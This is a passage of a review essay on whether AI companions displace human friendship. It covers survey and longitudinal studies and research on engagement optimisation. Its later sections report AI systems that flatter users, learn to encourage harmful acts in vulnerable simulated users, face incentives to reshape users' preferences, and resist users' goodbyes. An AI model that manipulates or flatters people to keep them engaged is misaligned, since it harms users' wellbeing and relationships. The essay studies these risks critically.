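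In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn's explanation is that connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so one would not expect chatbot use to change it. Someone could feel cut off for a time and still truthfully say that they have people who care about them. Large events can affect the connection measure, since Hedrih reports that break-ups tended to lower it. If chatbot use affects it too, the effect is probably smaller than the effect of losing a partner.

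Chance may also have played a part. The isolation result rests on one question, which measures a feeling less precisely than several would. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Finding a significant result for only one of the two measures does not prove that AI use affects isolation and connection differently, because both effects could be small and about the same size.

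As in the French trial, the rise in isolation suggests that people still wanted company, unless they took "isolated" to describe only their circumstances.

"Social purposes" also covered different activities, from seeking companionship to asking for advice on life decisions. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn's team, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to go ahead with it than those who talked to the AI about something unrelated. An average over a year could combine uses that encourage contact with other people and uses that discourage it.

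### A year on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who had chosen to use Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters such as heroes, therapists or lovers. An average of twelve months later, 439 of them answered a second survey. About half had already used the product for more than a year when the study began, so the team could not observe how they started using it.

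The team scored how intensively people used the product from their daily time on it, the number of characters they confided in and how far it had become part of their routine. Among people who started out alike on the other things the team measured, those who used the product one standard deviation more intensively at the start scored, on average, about 0.32 standard deviations higher on companionship use a year later.

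Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship can grow out of repeated use, whatever someone's original reason for trying the product. Two features of the study may have inflated the evidence for this. In the first survey, people had to name a single main purpose, while in the second they rated each purpose separately. Someone who first ticked "entertainment" but already thought of a character as a friend would appear to have become a companion user during the year. The team also gave a companionship score of zero to the 108 people who had quit. Light users were more likely to quit, so this scoring strengthens the link between intensive use and later companionship.

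The team repeated the analysis without the people who quit, and also with a measure of companionship based on how people described their relationship with the characters.

| Measure of companionship at follow-up | All 439 | The 331 still using it |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of their purposes | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Their own descriptions | 0.20 | 0.10 (could be chance) |

The link is therefore less certain than it appears from the figure of 0.32. The number of continuing users who described the relationship as companionship rose from 173 to 217, which is other evidence of a drift in that direction. But people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to keep using the product than anyone else, and a quarter of those who returned to the study had given it up, so if a companion habit forms, many people evidently break it.

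### Less time with people, measured once

At follow-up, people who used Character.AI more intensively spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), as the displacement hypothesis predicts. The figure comes from one question about the past week, with six answers ranging from under ten minutes a day to over three hours. Men also spent less time with others in person, and this association was slightly stronger (−0.22).

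In the first survey, the team did not ask how much time people spent with others in person, so it measured AI use and human contact at the same moment. The study therefore cannot establish which changed first, even though the surveys were twelve months apart. The heavy users may have seen just as little of other people a year earlier.

Zhang and colleagues go on to estimate how much this lost contact matters for well-being. They multiply the link between AI use and time in person by the link between time in person and well-being:

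−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose AI use was one standard deviation heavier would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. Multiplying the two coefficients assumes that AI use reduces contact and that contact improves well-being. If unhappy people avoid company and turn to an AI, the same coefficients could appear without either assumption being true.

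In the test that makes most use of the year between surveys, Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between AI use at the start and later well-being (−0.03), after controlling for well-being at the start and AI use at follow-up. The negative link came through people who were still using the product heavily at follow-up, when the team also measured their well-being. When the team simulated levels of use between the surveys, the link stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use came to resemble use at the start. That pattern could reflect a recent effect of AI, but it is equally consistent with people using AI more when they feel low.

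The loss of participants is also a serious problem. Of the original group, 63% did not return, often because they had left the website where the team recruited them. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. Happy heavy users were therefore especially likely to be missing, which could make heavy use look worse among those who remained. The team adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but this could not correct for differences that the first survey did not record.

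### Users with few close ties

In an earlier study, the same group surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once, and 237 of them shared their conversations. The study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Only 11.8% of the users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described a character in words such as "friend" or "partner".

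People with fewer close ties were more likely to use the product mainly for companionship. However, network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who did so, so other factors must explain most of why people turn to an AI companion. The typical user, at least in this group, was not someone without friends.

Companion users reported lower well-being than other equally heavy users. For most people, heavier use went with higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.30). For those who came mainly for companionship, the coefficient was about 0.31 lower, so there was almost no association. This difference between the groups did not appear when the researchers identified companion users from their descriptions instead.

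The team also asked whether an AI companion makes up for a lack of friends. If it did, companionship use should have gone with better well-being among people with few close ties than among people with many. It made no such difference. But the results for overall intensity are more favourable to AI than the team's discussion suggests:

link between intensity and well-being = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

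The link is 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but it could equally mean that heavy use helps people with few friends most. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links intense use by people with small networks to poor well-being. People with small networks did report lower well-being on average, but the heavier users among them tended to report higher well-being than lighter users.

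A single survey cannot show which of these readings is correct. Zhang and colleagues accept that unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from an AI and to use it intensively.

### What people wrote before and after joining a Replika forum

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined posts by Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". It compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after they first contributed to a Replika forum. The study matched 1,984 Replika users with three comparison groups on how much they posted, the words they used and earlier signs of distress. One group had posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants, and the third about neither.

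It then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In an invented example, if lonely posts rose from 1.0% to 1.8% among Replika users and from 1.0% to 1.3% in a comparison group, the estimate would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 percentage points. This calculation removes fixed differences between the groups and changes that affected everyone on Reddit.

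The share of posts that software classified as lonely rose more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups, by roughly half a percentage point. Signs of suicidal thinking also rose relative to all three groups, by about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The Replika users also wrote more about relationships, which does not look like a loss of interest in other people, although some of those relationships were presumably with Replika.

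Evidence on contact with others was mixed. On Reddit, Replika users' ratio of replies to new threads fell compared with that of people who posted about chatbots or voice assistants, but not compared with that of people who posted about neither. Fewer replies on Reddit also don't necessarily mean less time with friends.

The method works only if the groups would have followed parallel paths had nobody taken up Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked that the paths were parallel beforehand, but a crisis around the time someone takes up Replika can break the pattern. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that interviewees often turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Someone who joins a Replika forum a week after a divorce will probably write more lonely posts over the next year, with or without Replika. People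 in the comparison groups had no particular reason to be in crisis on their starting dates.

The starting date is also uncertain, because it is the date of a person's first post in a Replika forum, and they may have used Replika for months by then. Posts in these forums can only fall in the second year, and people go there to talk about companionship, so some of the increase may reflect where they were writing more than how they felt.

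Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that AI support raises the "perceived cost" of human relationships and that "over time, people stop reaching out." That would be the kind of preference change the comparison-standards theory describes. The Reddit data cannot establish it because they don't record whether anyone stopped contacting their friends.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

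*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. OpenAI can observe use directly instead of relying on what people remember. Software classified the conversations for signs of emotion, so no person had to read them.

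Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In a survey that received 4,076 replies, heavy users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did so. Very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence and a sense of socialising less.

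This resembles the pattern that Becker and Murphy expect of strongly habit-forming goods, in which a few heavy users differ greatly from the average. It does not prove habit, because use of almost any product is uneven. The team selected heavy users by how many voice messages they sent on a single day, and some may have been having an unusual week. The survey appeared only on the website, but OpenAI had first offered the voice mode only on phones, so many voice users may never have seen the survey.

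### Were they withdrawing already?

People who are already withdrawing from others may take up AI, which is the main alternative to the view that AI causes the withdrawal. Some withdrawal certainly had other causes, because it happened before ChatGPT existed. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Valeria Pfeifer analyzed audio recordings and found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total fall of 28%.

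The two accounts predict different things about the results above.

| Result | If withdrawing people turn to AI | If AI makes people withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, then more AI use (Folk and Dunn) | Expected | Not expected |
| More AI use, then more isolation (Folk and Dunn) | Not expected, unless the withdrawal was still getting worse | Expected |
| More AI use, then no clear fall in connection (Folk and Dunn) | Expected | Mild evidence against |
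| Heavy use and little time in person together (Zhang and colleagues) | Expected | Expected |
| Early use with no direct link to later well-being (Zhang and colleagues) | Expected | Mild evidence against |
| More lonely posts after joining a forum (Yuan and colleagues) | Expected if people joined in a crisis | Expected |

The rise in isolation after heavier AI use is the hardest finding to explain by prior withdrawal, but a withdrawal that is still under way could produce it. Suppose a man becomes depressed in March. He starts talking to an AI within days, but his friends don't stop inviting him out until the summer. His AI use rises before his isolation does, even though the depression caused both. Folk and Dunn's questions about life events would not detect this.

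In the French trial, people randomly assigned to talk to an AI every day became lonelier, and prior social withdrawal cannot explain that result. The trial does not show how much of the isolation among voluntary users comes from AI. Guingrich and Graziano also assigned people at random to use Replika for three weeks and found no measurable difference in loneliness, so the effect may well be small or depend on the kind of conversation.

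The rival explanation also leaves open whether the preference for human company changed. The surveys recorded how isolated people felt and, in one case, how much time they spent with others. They did not report whether people would have chosen a friend or an AI if both had been equally easy to reach.

Both accounts could be true at once. Stanford HAI warns of a vicious circle, in which people with few friends turn to an AI, see even less of others and grow lonelier. This feedback need not escalate. If, again using invented figures, one extra unit of isolation raised AI use by 0.1 units and each extra unit of AI use raised isolation by 0.1, one pass through the circle would add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 units of isolation. If both effects were 0.5, it would add 0.25. The average across all users could be close to the first case even if a small number of heavy users were in the second.

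## What users say, and what happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn

When users have been asked in surveys to compare talking to a friend with talking to an AI, most of their answers have favoured friends. People in the year-long surveys were not asked which they would rather do.

### How young people compare AI with their friends

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families about technology. In the spring of 2025, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Companions included general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them for personal conversation, but not when they used them for homework.

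| Question | Who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time with AI companions compared with friends, "online or in-person" | 758 users | More with friends 80%, about equal 13%, more with AI 6% |
| "How do conversations with AI companions compare to conversations with your real-life friends?" | All 1,060 | AI less satisfying 67%, about the same 21%, more satisfying 10% |
| Whether they had ever chosen an AI companion "instead of a real person" for something important or serious | 758 users | Never 66%, once or twice 17%, occasionally 12%, frequently 4% |

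The answers about time are weak evidence of what teenagers prefer. School keeps them among their friends for much of the day, and more than a quarter of the users talked to an AI less than a few times a month. Almost anyone in those circumstances would spend more time with friends than with an AI, whatever they preferred.

The satisfaction figures include guesses, because Robb and Mann also put this question to the 28% who had never used an AI companion. If all of those non-users answered "less satisfying", then about 408 of the 758 users (54%) did too, and 43% of users found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. So most users preferred conversations with friends even in this worst case, but the share who didn't could be well above the published 31%.

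A third of users had taken a serious matter to an AI instead of a person, about half of them only once or twice. The wording suggests that a person was available, but a teenager who turned to an AI because everyone else was asleep might also have answered yes. Users could pick up to three reasons for using AI companions, and they most often chose entertainment (30%) and curiosity (28%). Fewer chose constant availability (17%) or the lack of judgement (14%), and fewer than one in ten said that AI was easier to talk to than real people or made them less lonely.

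The survey also found some support for the stimulation hypothesis. 39% of users said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with an AI, most often starting a conversation. The survey relied on users' own judgement of their progress and did not measure whether those conversations went any better.

Common Sense Media's figures suggest that a small group, perhaps one user in twenty, already spends more time with AI than with friends. They don't support the broader claim made by its founder, James Steyer, who described a generation that is replacing human connection in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

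A larger survey found a similar ranking in other countries. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and published the results in November 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, while about 93% had a close friend they saw in person. In most countries, young people more often rated their AI companionship medium than high or low. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Gallup's researchers caution against comparing these ratings with those for friends, since people may expect different things from each.

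According to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the survey, 68% of respondents with close online friends wanted more time with friends in person. Online contact had evidently not removed the wish to meet, but these online friends were human, so the finding may not apply to AI companions.

Young people who used AI for companionship were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led to the AI use or followed from it. Asking young people what helps them would not settle the matter either. Gault reports that those who scrolled through online content when lonely found it nearly as helpful as others found seeing a friend, yet watching short videos was associated with lower life satisfaction.

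### What a single survey leaves out

All these rankings measure preferences at a single point in time, so they don't show how those preferences are changing. A boy who now finds AI less satisfying than his friends may be gradually coming to like it more, or he may have tried it eagerly last year and grown bored.

Comparing age groups can't separate the effects of growing older from differences between generations, so it can't replace following the same people over time. In the Common Sense survey, 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusted an AI companion's information or advice, against 20% of those aged 15 to 17. The younger group may become more sceptical as they grow up, or they may belong to a generation that met AI earlier and will keep trusting it. These two possibilities have opposite implications for how stable preferences are.

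Repeating the survey every year with new teenagers would show whether the whole population was changing. It could still miss changes in individuals, because a tenth of users might turn away from their friends while another tenth turned back. Only questioning the same people again would detect that.

### Accounts from committed users

Adults who use AI for company can be attached to it and still prefer people. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", 40% would miss it a bit and 36% not at all. Since 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends and family, at least 13% would miss it a lot without preferring it.

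Whether AI can meet the need to belong may depend on whether users believe that it cares about them. In the survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent thought that it did not, but was "good at making me feel like it does", and added that giving to others is an important part of real relationships. That respondent would probably still want friends however kind the AI became.

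Users of earlier systems described effects in both directions. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They collected the answers in late 2021, when Replika combined an early language model with scripted conversations, so the students were describing a much weaker product than today's companions.

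Maples and colleagues asked students an optional, open-ended question about how Replika had affected their relationships with people. They separately analysed 30 students who had said, without being asked, that Replika stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% said Replika stimulated their human relationships and 8% said it displaced them. The remaining 69% reported neither, but some may have noticed a change and not mentioned it, since the question was optional. Among the 30, 37% reported stimulation and 13% reported displacement.

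One student coped better with stress in a relationship because of Replika's advice, and another had learned from it to be "more empathetic and human". These benefits are plausible, but the three-to-one ratio probably makes Replika's effects look better than they are. Students who had given it up within a month could not take part, and those who remained had a reason to think well of a habit they had kept. Displacement is also easier to overlook than stimulation, because a student may never notice the phone calls he didn't make but will remember an argument that Replika helped to settle.

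People who consider an AI their partner are even more committed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed the most popular posts in a Reddit community of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. Many members had not been looking for a partner and became attached while using AI for something practical, and some wore wedding rings. Members reported less loneliness and better mental health, but they also worried about emotional dependency and grieved when an update changed their companion.

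These posts are good evidence that such attachments exist and matter to people, but poor evidence of how common each experience is. *Technically Love* (2026) notes that Reddit's pseudonyms encourage people to discuss sensitive things they might not share under their own names. But members of this community defend one another against stigma, so someone who had lost his friends because of his AI relationship might be reluctant to say so there, and someone who had ended such a relationship would have little reason to post.

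*Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about attachment. Among the 970 posts that focused on relationships, companionship and romance each made up about 46% and sexual content 8%.

### When the company changes the companion

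Changes to a product could reveal more than what users say about it. People may take up an AI companion because of a crisis, but when a company alters its product, it affects thousands of users on the same day, whatever is happening in their lives.

In early 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app, and restored it for existing users some weeks later. De Freitas and colleagues found that, after the removal, users felt their companion had lost its identity, mourned the loss, and valued the altered version less than the original. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, but withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

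Nobody appears to have measured, in either case, whether these users then turned to people, to another AI or to neither, which would be good evidence about their preferences. Forum posts record grief and anger, but not whether the writers contacted friends afterwards. People can also grieve for a companion and still want friends as much as ever, as was the case for viewers who lost a favourite television character.

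The protests do suggest a preference for a particular companion. Users who campaigned for the old version wanted it back even though other chatbots were easy to find and at least some users had people they could call. If they thought of the companion as an individual, a new AI could not replace it, just as a new brother could not replace a lost one.

Users' loyalty to a particular companion may not last. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a generic chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. At first participants saw Study Bot differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge, and how they saw their companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. People seem to carry their way of relating to one AI over to the next.

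If so, someone who loses a companion could form a similar bond with another AI within weeks, without ever feeling deprived enough to seek human company. Hwang and colleagues did not test this directly. Their participants still had their own companions, and about a quarter dropped out. Coming to see two chatbots as alike is also different from caring about both. A person in mourning might compare every reply with the old companion's and give up on the new one.

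The need-to-belong theory predicts that people who lose a caring bond will look for another, but it does not specify whether the new bond will be with a human. The two product changes would be a weak test of whether people turn to humans, because users lost only one version of one companion and could get another AI the same day. In the trial that blocked AI assistants for two weeks, participants saw more of other people, but most of them had used AI for work, so the result may not apply to people who lose a companion.

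A better study of the next such change would need a record of how often users saw friends beforehand. It could compare users of the altered feature with users of the same app who had never used it. If the first group began to see their friends more often, they probably still wanted human company. If they moved to another AI, they might have come to prefer AI, or they might have had no friends to see.

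### When human company is out of reach

Many users have few people to turn to, so it would be unfair to conclude from their choices that they prefer machines. *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* gathered written accounts from Replika users. Of the 59 who explained why they had started using it, 14 wanted to relieve loneliness, often because they had few chances to see people or were very anxious around them. A 21-year-old man was living alone, and a 22-year-old man was alone in hospital. Four others had a health problem that limited their mobility and wanted to make up for the contact they had lost.

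The man in hospital had only an empty room as an alternative to Replika, so his choice does not show that he preferred AI to people. If anything, it suggests that he wanted company. The same motive appears in a milder form in app reviews that *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* collected around 2020. One reviewer recommended Replika for times when "all your friends are busy."

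Users may also have people around them in whom they can't safely confide. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, one person called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me." Another vented suicidal feelings to AI because it would respond without "judgment or action". That is an advantage to someone who fears losing a job or being taken to hospital against their will, but it is also a danger, because action sometimes keeps a suicidal person alive. The 30 students who credited Replika with preventing a suicide attempt are a reason not to dismiss such use, though nobody can know what they would have done without it.

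Young people can be surrounded by others and still lack someone they feel safe talking to. The 74, an American news site about education, describes a March 2026 report by the Rithm Project, which surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24. Lee, one of its researchers, argues that young people do not feel allowed to be their unfiltered selves with others, so they turn to an AI that affirms them. If she is right, making friendships more forgiving would do more to bring young people back to human company than making AI less pleasant.

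Lack of access to human company explains some use of AI companions very well, but it can't explain most of it. Among the students that Maples and colleagues surveyed, 90% were lonely, yet 90% also felt they had medium to high support from other people, so most evidently had someone to call. Among Character.AI users, having few close ties explained very little about who came mainly for companionship.

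Lack of access can also be partly a matter of belief. A socially anxious man may wrongly think that nobody wants to hear from him, as commuters did about strangers on trains. The obstacle is still real to him, but a few good conversations might remove it, which they could not do for someone unable to leave a hospital bed.

Someone who starts talking to an AI because no one else is there may grow used to it and come to prefer it even when people are available again. Researchers could have followed the man in hospital to see whether this happened to him. If he stopped using Replika once he was home and his friends could visit, he had only lacked company. If he still preferred talking to Replika when his friends came round, his taste had probably changed, though he hadn't chosen the circumstances that changed it.

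## What engagement optimisation does when preferences can move

Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system to increase how much or how long people use it. It could affect the desire for human company if that desire is influenceable, meaning that the system meant to satisfy it can also change it. A long stay in hospital might lead someone to prefer an AI to people, although nobody planned it. A company could unintentionally have the same effect on many users at once by keeping whichever version of its AI people use most.

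### How a behaviour survives selection

Chai runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbot more engaging. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations and labelled the chatbot's replies by what users did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Other schemes used star ratings, or whether the user had asked for a different reply. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

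The team tested each version on live users for about twelve hours. If a version lengthened conversations more than the previous best, they compared it with the original chatbot for thirty days, on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The new method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%. The underlying model was very small by today's standards, but the steps would be the same with a better one.

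Engagement optimisation can reward replies that draw users away from their friends, even though nothing in the procedure refers to friends. Suppose a man complains about work, and the chatbot drafts two replies. One asks whether he has talked to his brother about it, and the other promises that the chatbot will always be there for him. If users write back more often after promises like that, the app will send more of them. If the promises also make him slightly less inclined to ring his brother, the company will have rewarded that effect without anyone intending or noticing it. The effect would also directly raise measured engagement, because he could spend more of his evenings on the app if he spent fewer with his brother.

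Selection could equally favour the first reply, because users might ring their brothers and come back to describe how it went. Training favours whichever behaviours happen to raise the chosen signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version included "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. An AI trained on that signal would be unlikely to keep users from their friends.

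A reward model can also learn to favour behaviours that do not cause engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it analysed, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already inclined to talk for longer may have been more likely to turn romantic. A reward model trained on Chai's labels would favour romantic replies in either case. Only a live test like Chai's would then show whether those replies increased engagement.

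### A model in which the person can change

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions open to the AI, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI chooses actions by following a rule called a policy, and the best policy earns the highest expected total score. A single, fixed reward function represents what the person wants.

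Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that it is fixed. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before. θ (theta) is the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge things. Θ is the set of cognitive states they could have. R_θ is the reward function of a person in state θ. T gives the probability of each next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the AI's action. Since the AI's action can change θ, it can change the standard by which the person judges the AI.

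To judge whether an AI influences someone, Carroll and colleagues compare its policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. A policy influences the person if their θ develops differently than it would have under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores highest on it influences the person. The incentive is a property of the objective, so it exists whether or not anyone at the company wants to change users or the AI has anything like a plan.

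Sometimes no single policy is best under every reward function a person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

### Ten hours with people or six

The following numbers are invented. A man first wants ten hours a week with people and two with an AI. Under one policy the AI leaves this alone. Under the other it moves him to six hours of each, and after a week he has come to want six of each. A simple score for how well a week suits him is:

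score = 20 − |hours with people − hours wanted| − |hours with AI − hours wanted|

| | Left alone (10 with people, 2 with AI) | Moved (6 with each) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by his first preferences | 20 | 12 |
| Judged by his later preferences | 12 | 20 |
| Hours with the AI | 2 | 6 |

The second policy leaves him 8 points a week worse off by his first preferences and 8 points better off by his later ones, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Whichever policy the AI follows, he ends up content with the result. A company that chose policies by hours of use would pick the second without considering either set of preferences. It would make the same choice if he still wanted ten hours with people and was missing them.

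In the example so far, an AI that aims at satisfaction has no reason to change his preferences. It does have a reason if his friends are less available than the AI. Suppose that friends cancel a fifth of the time he plans with them, while the AI never cancels. If the AI leaves his preferences alone, he gets 8 of the 10 hours he wants with people and scores 18. If he comes to want six hours with each, he gets 4.8 hours with people and all 6 with the AI, and scores 18.8. In the week of the change, he scores only 10.8 because he still has his old preferences.

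Carroll and colleagues distinguish several objectives by whose judgement counts at each step, and three of them give different answers here.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each week | When changing him is the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those he started with | Never |
| Real-time reward | Those he has that week | If the AI is optimised over more than ten weeks |
| Final reward | Those he ends with | From the first week |

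The ten-week figure comes from comparing total scores. Over H weeks, leaving him alone scores 18H, while changing him scores 10.8 + 18.8(H − 1), and the two are equal when H is 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then optimising real-time reward over a long enough period will favour the change.

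Even an AI optimised only to keep people satisfied could have an incentive to make them want fewer friends, because a wish for AI company is easier to grant. Real systems seldom optimise any of these objectives exactly. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard training on human ratings is more like final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

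The model leaves out a lot. A person's preferences do not flip within a week, and nobody knows how to write down a real user's θ. The model also assumes that the man's scores before and after his preferences change are comparable, which is doubtful.

### One conversation or many months

Carroll and colleagues show why optimising an AI for a single conversation is only partly safe. The AI cannot gain from effects that come after the conversation. A longer period allows kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives the benefits time to outweigh the drawbacks, as in the ten-week example. But optimising over a short period leaves out delayed drawbacks. A system optimised only for the next click will choose clickbait even though it loses the reader's trust, whereas a system optimised over a longer period will not.

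The length of the test matters in the same way for companionship. Strong and weak habits look alike at first, so a company that compared two versions of an AI companion for a day would see no difference between them, but if it compared them for a month, it would keep the more habit-forming one.

Optimising directly for use over months is technically difficult, because when a user returns the next week, it is hard to tell which of a hundred replies brought him back. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, worked on this problem at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. They trained a model to predict many things a user might do after each reply, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight or returning within seven days. They could then choose replies by any combination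 of these predictions and see how simulated users responded.

Choosing replies only by how likely the user was to return raised expected retention by 0.78 percentage points. A mixture of 26 signals, including return, raised it by 1.54 points. Choosing replies only by whether the user would agree with the chatbot raised it by 1.47 points, or 95% as much as the mixture. Zhu and colleagues warn that their simulation is more reliable for ranking methods than for estimating the size of their effects, so the 95% is rough. Still, the result suggests that a company could pursue long-term retention by optimising for a short-term signal that encourages flattery. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages to the version optimised for agreement and expressed less distress, which the team interprets as people revealing less about themselves rather than feeling better.

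The team considered that version sycophantic and did not release it. They trained Ash on the mixture instead and tested it on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 in each group. The share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 points. Sessions became 19% shorter, and total time on the app did not change significantly. Users expressed more positive feelings and agreed with Ash somewhat more often (15.0% of their messages, up from 13.4%). They also more often reported having done something rewarding (5.9%, up from 5.3%), which could include seeing a friend. The team did not measure users' contact with other people, so it is unclear whether those who returned to Ash more often sought out other people less.

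### Training on users' approval

Training an AI on ratings instead of hours of use lets users mark it down for wasting their time, but it can still reward harmful behaviour when users approve of things that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One group of simulated users told the AI, acting as a therapist, that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model had been trained for safety and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

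In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Mixing in safety training did little to prevent this. Removing conversations that another AI judged harmful worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

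If this happened with a companion, it might discourage only its loneliest users from seeing friends, and a test of average users would miss it. But Williams and colleagues made the vulnerable users fairly easy to identify by having another AI write descriptions that hinted they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist. Real users' weaknesses may be harder to detect. The users were also simulated, and none of the four settings was about seeing friends. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it does.

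A milder real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

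OpenAI's choice of which version of ChatGPT to release then added to the effect of training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI had tested several candidates on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of the version it later released and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, though nobody appears to have intended to build a model that flatters people.

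OpenAI's process had selected sycophantic behaviour. This matters for the desire for company because sycophantic AI slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. No one measured how the behaviour affected the friendships of OpenAI's users.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users talking when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first found that people said goodbye to a chatbot, rather than just closing it, in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the system, and more often in long ones. The team then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye.

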